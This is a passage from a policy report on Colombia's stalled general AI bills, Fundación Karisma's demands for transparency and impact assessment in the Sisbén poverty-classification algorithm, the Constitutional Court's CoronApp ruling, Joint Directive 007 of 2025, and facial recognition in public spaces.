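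Opponents of regulation can also use the argument against a general law. Lorenzo Villegas, a technology lawyer, told the 2024 hearing that Congress should concentrate on a few worrying applications, a position similar to Karisma's. But he also said that no risks had materialised in Colombia, that there was no hurry, and that the ethical framework resolved most of the concerns. Moreno answered that harm was already occurring, citing facial recognition at a football stadium and the algorithms behind Sisbén. Beatriz Botero Arcila took a more moderate view in *Regulación de inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, FEDe. Colombia's commentary on bills 200 and 59, warning of an excessive burden on a young industry with few reported incidents.

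Karisma's approach protects people only if the narrower rules follow. Otherwise the result is the one Villegas wanted, with existing law and voluntary principles.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Colombia still has no general AI law. Statutory bills lapse if they are not passed within one legislative year, and ordinary bills lapse after two, or after one if they have not had their first debate. None of the 2023 and 2024 bills can therefore still be pending.

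| Bill | Type | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| 200 of 2023, House | Statutory | Awaiting first debate in March 2024; lapsed by June 2024 |
| 154 of 2024, House | Statutory | Hearing in September 2024; lapsed by June 2025 |
| 442 of 2025, Senate | Government bill | Lapsed in June 2025 |
| 43 of 2025, Senate (324, House) | Government bill | Archived on 19 June 2026 |
| 25 of 2026 | General bill | Pending in August 2026 |

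The lapse dates for bills 200 and 154 follow from the time limits.

Bill 43 failed despite unusual support. In September 2025, President Petro sent Congress an urgency message, which is meant to speed up a bill. A joint group from both chambers met at least three times and organised technical discussions, and Bernal spoke of consensus in December. The committees received a favourable report that month but never debated the bill. Lozano (2026) reported in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley* that the technology industry had asked Congress to archive it. The industry argued that 91.8% of Colombian companies were small or medium-sized and that only 2.4% of those used AI. These figures support lighter duties for small firms but have little bearing on how the state should use AI.

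The new Congress took office in July 2026 and soon had general AI bills before it again. Bill 25 largely repeats bill 43, with changes to the principles on local knowledge and free competition, according to a lawyer quoted in Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026). In Revista Raya, Lozano counted at least three general proposals within a month of the archiving. In October, Lozano mentioned two, one in the House and one by Senator John Amaya Rodríguez. No vote on any of them was known as of early December.

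Their prospects look uncertain. Villegas, who had also opposed the 2024 bill, told Semana that President de la Espriella's government would probably not back the refiled bill as it stood. The government's priorities in Congress in November included a fiscal adjustment law and an anti-terrorism statute, according to El Espectador's *El Congreso entra en su recta final* (2026).

In July, the political party Centro Democrático also proposed a narrower bill, *Armonización de la Inteligencia Artificial para el Trabajo* (2026), which deals only with AI and work. This is close to one of the areas Karisma wanted Congress to regulate separately, but Karisma has made no known comment on the bill.

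## Karisma's demands for transparency and impact assessment in public-sector AI

Karisma used Sisbén as its example when it asked Congress in 2023 to regulate automated decisions by the state. Joan López Solano wrote most of Karisma's reports on Sisbén.

Sisbén, which dates from 1994, combines a database of personal information about households with an algorithm that classifies them by poverty. At least 19 national programmes use the classification, including subsidised health care, cash transfers and housing, so a family can lose several kinds of support because of one mistake.

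### How Sisbén classifies people

Municipal offices survey each household for Sisbén with a form of 77 questions about housing, health, education, work, income and spending. They send the answers to the DNP, which designs the survey, runs the algorithm and certifies the result. Since 2021 that result has been a group instead of a score from 0 to 100. According to the Alcaldía de Cali, the city government, group A is for people in extreme poverty, B for poor households that can earn somewhat more, C for people at risk of falling into poverty and D for people who are not poor. Subgroups run from A1 to D21, according to El Cronista's *Reclasificación del Sisbén*. Each programme decides whom it serves, so a place in Sisbén does not guarantee a benefit.

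Earlier versions of Sisbén looked mainly at a household's standard of living. In document 3877 of 2016, CONPES decided that this was a poor guide to a household's ability to earn and that the weights given to the variables were outdated. The current algorithm predicts earning capacity from data on education, health and work. The DNP also checks people's answers against at least 36 public and private databases. If it finds an inconsistency, it marks the record "under verification", and a person who does not resolve the problem within six months can lose benefits.

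Outsiders can see the survey questions, and a household can see its group, but the DNP keeps secret the rules that determine the group from the household's answers. In 2019 Karisma asked for the studies behind the choice of variables, the units of measurement and details of how the algorithm predicts income. The DNP refused, saying disclosure could lead to fraud and compromise "the macroeconomic and financial stability of the country" (quoted in Lopez, *Experimenting with Poverty*, 2020).

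People also see little of their own records. Lopez-Solano (2023) found in *Recomendaciones de derechos humanos para la regulación del uso de datos* that the online portal shows only an identity number, the municipality, the dates of the last survey and update, the group and whether the record is valid. For anything else, people must go to the public bodies that hold it. So a family can learn that it is in group C without learning which answer or database put it there.

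### What Karisma's research found

For the 2020 report, Lopez read contracts, training materials, policy documents and replies to information requests. One contract was an August 2018 agreement between the DNP and Experian, the company behind the credit bureau Datacrédito. The DNP would receive income estimates and details of people's loans, credit cards and phone contracts. Experian would receive non-confidential Sisbén information to develop services for banks lending to low-income people. Experian accepted no liability for the quality of its data, although an error could put a household under verification.

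In the second project, iNNpulsa, a publicly funded business agency, put out a call in 2019 for a company to model which people in Sisbén were prone to fraud. Lopez objected to both projects because people had given their data to obtain social support and could hardly refuse, since refusing meant exclusion from Sisbén. The DNP did have a reason to look for errors, because an earlier comparison with health and pension records had flagged 653,000 cases of apparently high incomes or registered deaths, though these flags did not prove fraud.

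In *El Sisbén IV, ciudadanía y redes sociales*, a study for Karisma, Maldonado Castañeda and Gómez (2022) of the Universidad del Rosario followed discussion of Sisbén on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube over 60 days. They found at least 26 Facebook groups about it, where people tried to work out why their classification had changed and feared losing benefits. State agencies answered questions mostly on Twitter. On other networks, influencers provided answers instead, which also exposed people to false information and scams. Social media users do not represent everyone in Sisbén, and the poorest households may not be online at all, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of confusion than of how common they are.

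By 2023 Karisma had detailed demands, which built on López Solano's *Datos y dignidad*, an earlier guide to the fair use of data in social protection. López Solano wanted the DNP to tell people which fact it had changed or questioned, which database the fact came from and how to appeal. The state would have to prove any inconsistency, and until then the household would keep its old classification. The DNP would also publish the model's rules, explain them in plain terms and stop exchanging data with credit bureaus.

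These reports document the rules and contracts well, but they do not measure how many households Sisbén puts in the wrong group, which would be very hard for outsiders to do without the formula.

Karisma also made a joint submission with Privacy International to the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, who later urged that the classification should not lead to automatic exclusion. Privacy International attributes this to the submission, though the order of events does not prove it. Fundación Karisma's *Comentarios al proyecto de decreto sobre el RUI* (2024) addresses the draft decree for the Universal Income Registry, which Congress created in 2023. El Cronista describes the registry as a replacement for Sisbén IV, but the DNP was still certifying Sisbén classifications in December 2025, according to an official letter from Alcaldía de Medellín (2025).

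### Judgment T-067 of 2025

The Constitutional Court addressed secrecy in a case about CoronApp, the government's COVID-19 application. On 6 August 2020, Juan Carlos Upegui Mejía asked the Agencia Nacional Digital (AND), the state's digital agency, for the application's source code and record of changes.

The AND refused in October, saying that the code could expose users' personal information and that the application was unfinished. Upegui replied that he had not asked for anyone's data. In November the AND refused again and added that the National Institute of Health held the copyright. Two lower courts ruled against Upegui in early 2021.

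The Corte Constitucional ruled in his favour on 26 February 2025 in *Sentencia T-067/25*, applying the harm test in Law 1712 of 2014, the transparency law. Under that test, a public body that withholds information must point to an exception in the law and prove that disclosure would cause present, probable and specific harm that outweighs the public interest. The agencies had done neither. The Court also noted that they could have protected users by keeping their data separate from the code and controlling access to it.

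The Court distinguished complete transparency, where people know all of a system's rules and how it was made, from meaningful transparency, where they know enough to understand and judge it. Meaningful transparency requires a plain-language explanation of how the system reached a result, and access for outside audits or inspections. The Court accepted that this can be better than publishing the code when publication would disproportionately endanger national security or trade secrets. The judgment does not give everyone a right to all of a system's code, but public bodies must choose whatever gives the most access without disproportionate harm to other rights.

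The Court then gave the AND, the Procuraduría and the Defensoría six months to issue minimum standards for the state's automated decision systems. That order led to the draft joint directive that Karisma commented on.

### The case for secrecy and Karisma's reply

The DNP argues that if people know which answers lead to a lower group, some will manipulate their answers, and money will go to households that do not need it. It relied on a 2003 study, according to which the classification is much more vulnerable once people know the formula. The study also suggested adding decoy questions.

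In the CoronApp case, the agencies cited users' privacy, the security of public health measures and copyright as reasons for withholding information. iNNpulsa refused to give Karisma information on its contracts, saying the contracts came under private law and concerned private information. A supplier could also argue that disclosure would reveal its trade secrets to competitors, and a security agency could argue that disclosure would help people evade or attack a system.

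Lopez-Solano replied that the 2003 study offered no proof and had mainly blamed municipal officials who manipulated Sisbén for political gain. Secrecy also prevents the people affected and groups working on poverty from checking the rules that distribute scarce public money. In its comments on the draft directive, Fundación Karisma argued that copyright protection of source code should affect only requests for that code, and that public bodies would still have to meet every other transparency duty.

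The risk of manipulation is more serious than Karisma's reply suggests. A policy note from Universidad de los Andes describes how local authorities carried out more interviews around the 1994 and 1997 elections, and how the method of manipulation changed after the algorithm became public in 1997. This is a reason to protect the exact weights and cut-off points, but it does not justify hiding a household's own data from it or keeping the formula from an independent auditor bound to confidentiality. The DNP can also now check many answers against other databases. Secrecy has not stopped people from trying to influence the result. Maldonado Castañeda and Gómez concluded that confusion about the criteria and fear of losing benefits encouraged people to misstate their circumstances.

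### The seven comments and the final directive

Fundación Karisma thought the draft responded to the Court's order, but it made seven criticisms:

1. **Enforcement.** The draft had no mechanisms to make public bodies comply. Besides restating existing legal duties, Karisma suggested that the Constitutional Court hold technical sessions where the responsible bodies would make commitments. It also wanted incentives for private contractors, which often say that only their public client has to answer requests.
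2. **Contracts.** State contracts often give suppliers broad copyright and trade secret protection. Karisma asked for guidance on clauses that would balance these interests with transparency.
3. **Exceptions.** Public bodies often cite copyright, national security, third parties' rights and trade secrets to refuse information. Karisma wanted clear instructions to interpret these exceptions narrowly.
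4. **Copyright.** The draft made copyright its first guiding principle, which could have led officials to read every other duty in its light.
5. **Phases.** It limited explainability to the implementation of a system and left out development, purchase and use.
6. **People.** It owed explanations only to citizens affected by a system, which could exclude journalists and watchdog groups.
7. **Impact assessment.** It said public bodies "may" adopt safeguards but must document and publish them. Karisma wanted a clear duty to assess a system's effects on people and their rights, from design to deactivation, with open participation throughout.

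The Procuraduría and the Defensoría issued the final text, *Directiva Conjunta No. 007* (2025), on 30 September 2025. The results in the table are the author's judgement, since Karisma is not known to have commented on the final version.

| Criticism | Final directive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Yearly survey, help for people who complain and a follow-up group, but no stated penalty for public bodies | Partly met |
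| Contracts | Clauses must urge suppliers to provide the required information; no model wording | Partly met |
| Exceptions | Public bodies must prove harm and cite a legal exception; no guidance on each exception | Partly met |
| Copyright | Not among the seven principles | Met |
| Phases | Explainability covers development, purchase, use and implementation | Met |
| People | Anyone may request information | Met |
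| Impact assessment | Compulsory before launch for listed sensitive uses; optional afterwards | Partly met |

The text moved closer to Karisma's position on every point, although no known document shows that its comments caused the changes. Some of the wording is still weak. Intellectual property is no longer a principle, but Article 13 still requires public bodies to protect it when they describe a system's decision criteria. The harm test in Article 19 covers "present or future" harm, while the Court referred only to present harm, which gives officials more grounds to refuse.

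### An illustration: Sisbén under the new rules

In a hypothetical case, the DNP moves a family from group B to group C after matching its record with an outside database, and the family loses a benefit. No known ruling applies the directive to Sisbén.

Article 13 sets stricter duties for systems that help decide who receives benefits, so it appears to cover Sisbén. The DNP would have to publish the general factors in the classification, the reasons for automating it, the kinds of data it uses, its measures against bias and how to request a review. The family could ask for an explanation, and so could a journalist with no connection to the case. If the DNP refused, it would have to prove the harm that disclosure would cause, rather than just say that the model is confidential.

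Karisma's full list of demands would go further by requiring the DNP to assess the effects of each new database before connecting it, with Sisbén users taking part, and to ensure that its contracts with credit bureaus allow for disclosure. The final directive requires an analysis before a system's launch. Because Sisbén IV has been in use since 2021, the DNP could argue that it has no duty to carry one out now. It must publish significant changes to the system, but the directive does not clearly require a new analysis for each change.

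### Who supervises public bodies

The rules also need a body that can check compliance. In its 2023 intervention on bill 200, Fundación Karisma asked Congress to find out whether the SIC had the capacity to carry out algorithmic audits and assessments, or whether another body should do so. By Karisma's account, the Procuraduría had never used its data protection powers, so nobody was protecting people's personal data while the state expanded its use of AI.

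Karisma gave no figures for this claim, and there is no known independent count of the Procuraduría's data protection cases. The directive gives the Procuraduría a more active role in transparency, but data protection is a separate job, because a public body can publish an accurate description of a system that still collects more personal data than the law allows. The Procuraduría could use the yearly survey to choose which systems to investigate, but the directive does not require this.

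Public bodies have begun to respond. Banco de la República, the central bank, has published an inventory of its algorithmic systems, last updated on 30 March 2026. The Agencia de Renovación del Territorio's *Algorithmic Transparency Declaration* states that the agency uses no such systems. In May 2026, UARIV's internal auditors asked its technology office for evidence on AI controls as part of a review that covered algorithmic transparency and human oversight. The law firm Cuatrecasas has advised that contractors must also apply the directive.

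*Caracterización de 125 Chatbots en el Sector Público Colombiano* (Castellanos-Sánchez, 2025) covers 125 public-sector chatbots, and the directive applies to many other kinds of software, so there is a lot to check. Because public bodies report on themselves, an incomplete inventory or a mistaken declaration may go unnoticed. The Procuraduría, the Defensoría and the AND were due to publish the first survey results in March 2026, but no published results are known, nor is any Sisbén impact analysis under the directive.

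### Facial recognition in public spaces

Karisma wants more than disclosure for some systems. In her 2022 presentation, Botero set out the call for a moratorium on facial recognition in public spaces until more was known about the technology and there were rules for its use. She argued that it makes mass surveillance easier, works without people's consent and threatens privacy and freedom of association. People cannot realistically avoid every camera in a city the way they can decline to use a face scan to open a bank account.

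In 2023, Fundación Karisma also argued that a system bought by the National Police and developed in the global north was likely to make more mistakes with women and racialised people. Better software could reduce those errors, but Botero's objection would remain, because a more accurate system is also better at tracking people.

The argument against a moratorium is that police would lose a tool for urgent searches. Bill 43 would have let them use it in those searches with a judge's permission. Karisma has not said how much information would justify ending the moratorium, or whether it would accept exceptions in the meantime.

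Colombia has no known national moratorium on facial recognition. The directive requires public bodies to disclose that a system uses biometric data, but they can still use the technology. The stricter duties apply to systems that profile people or predict crime, so police could argue that these duties don't cover software that only matches faces.
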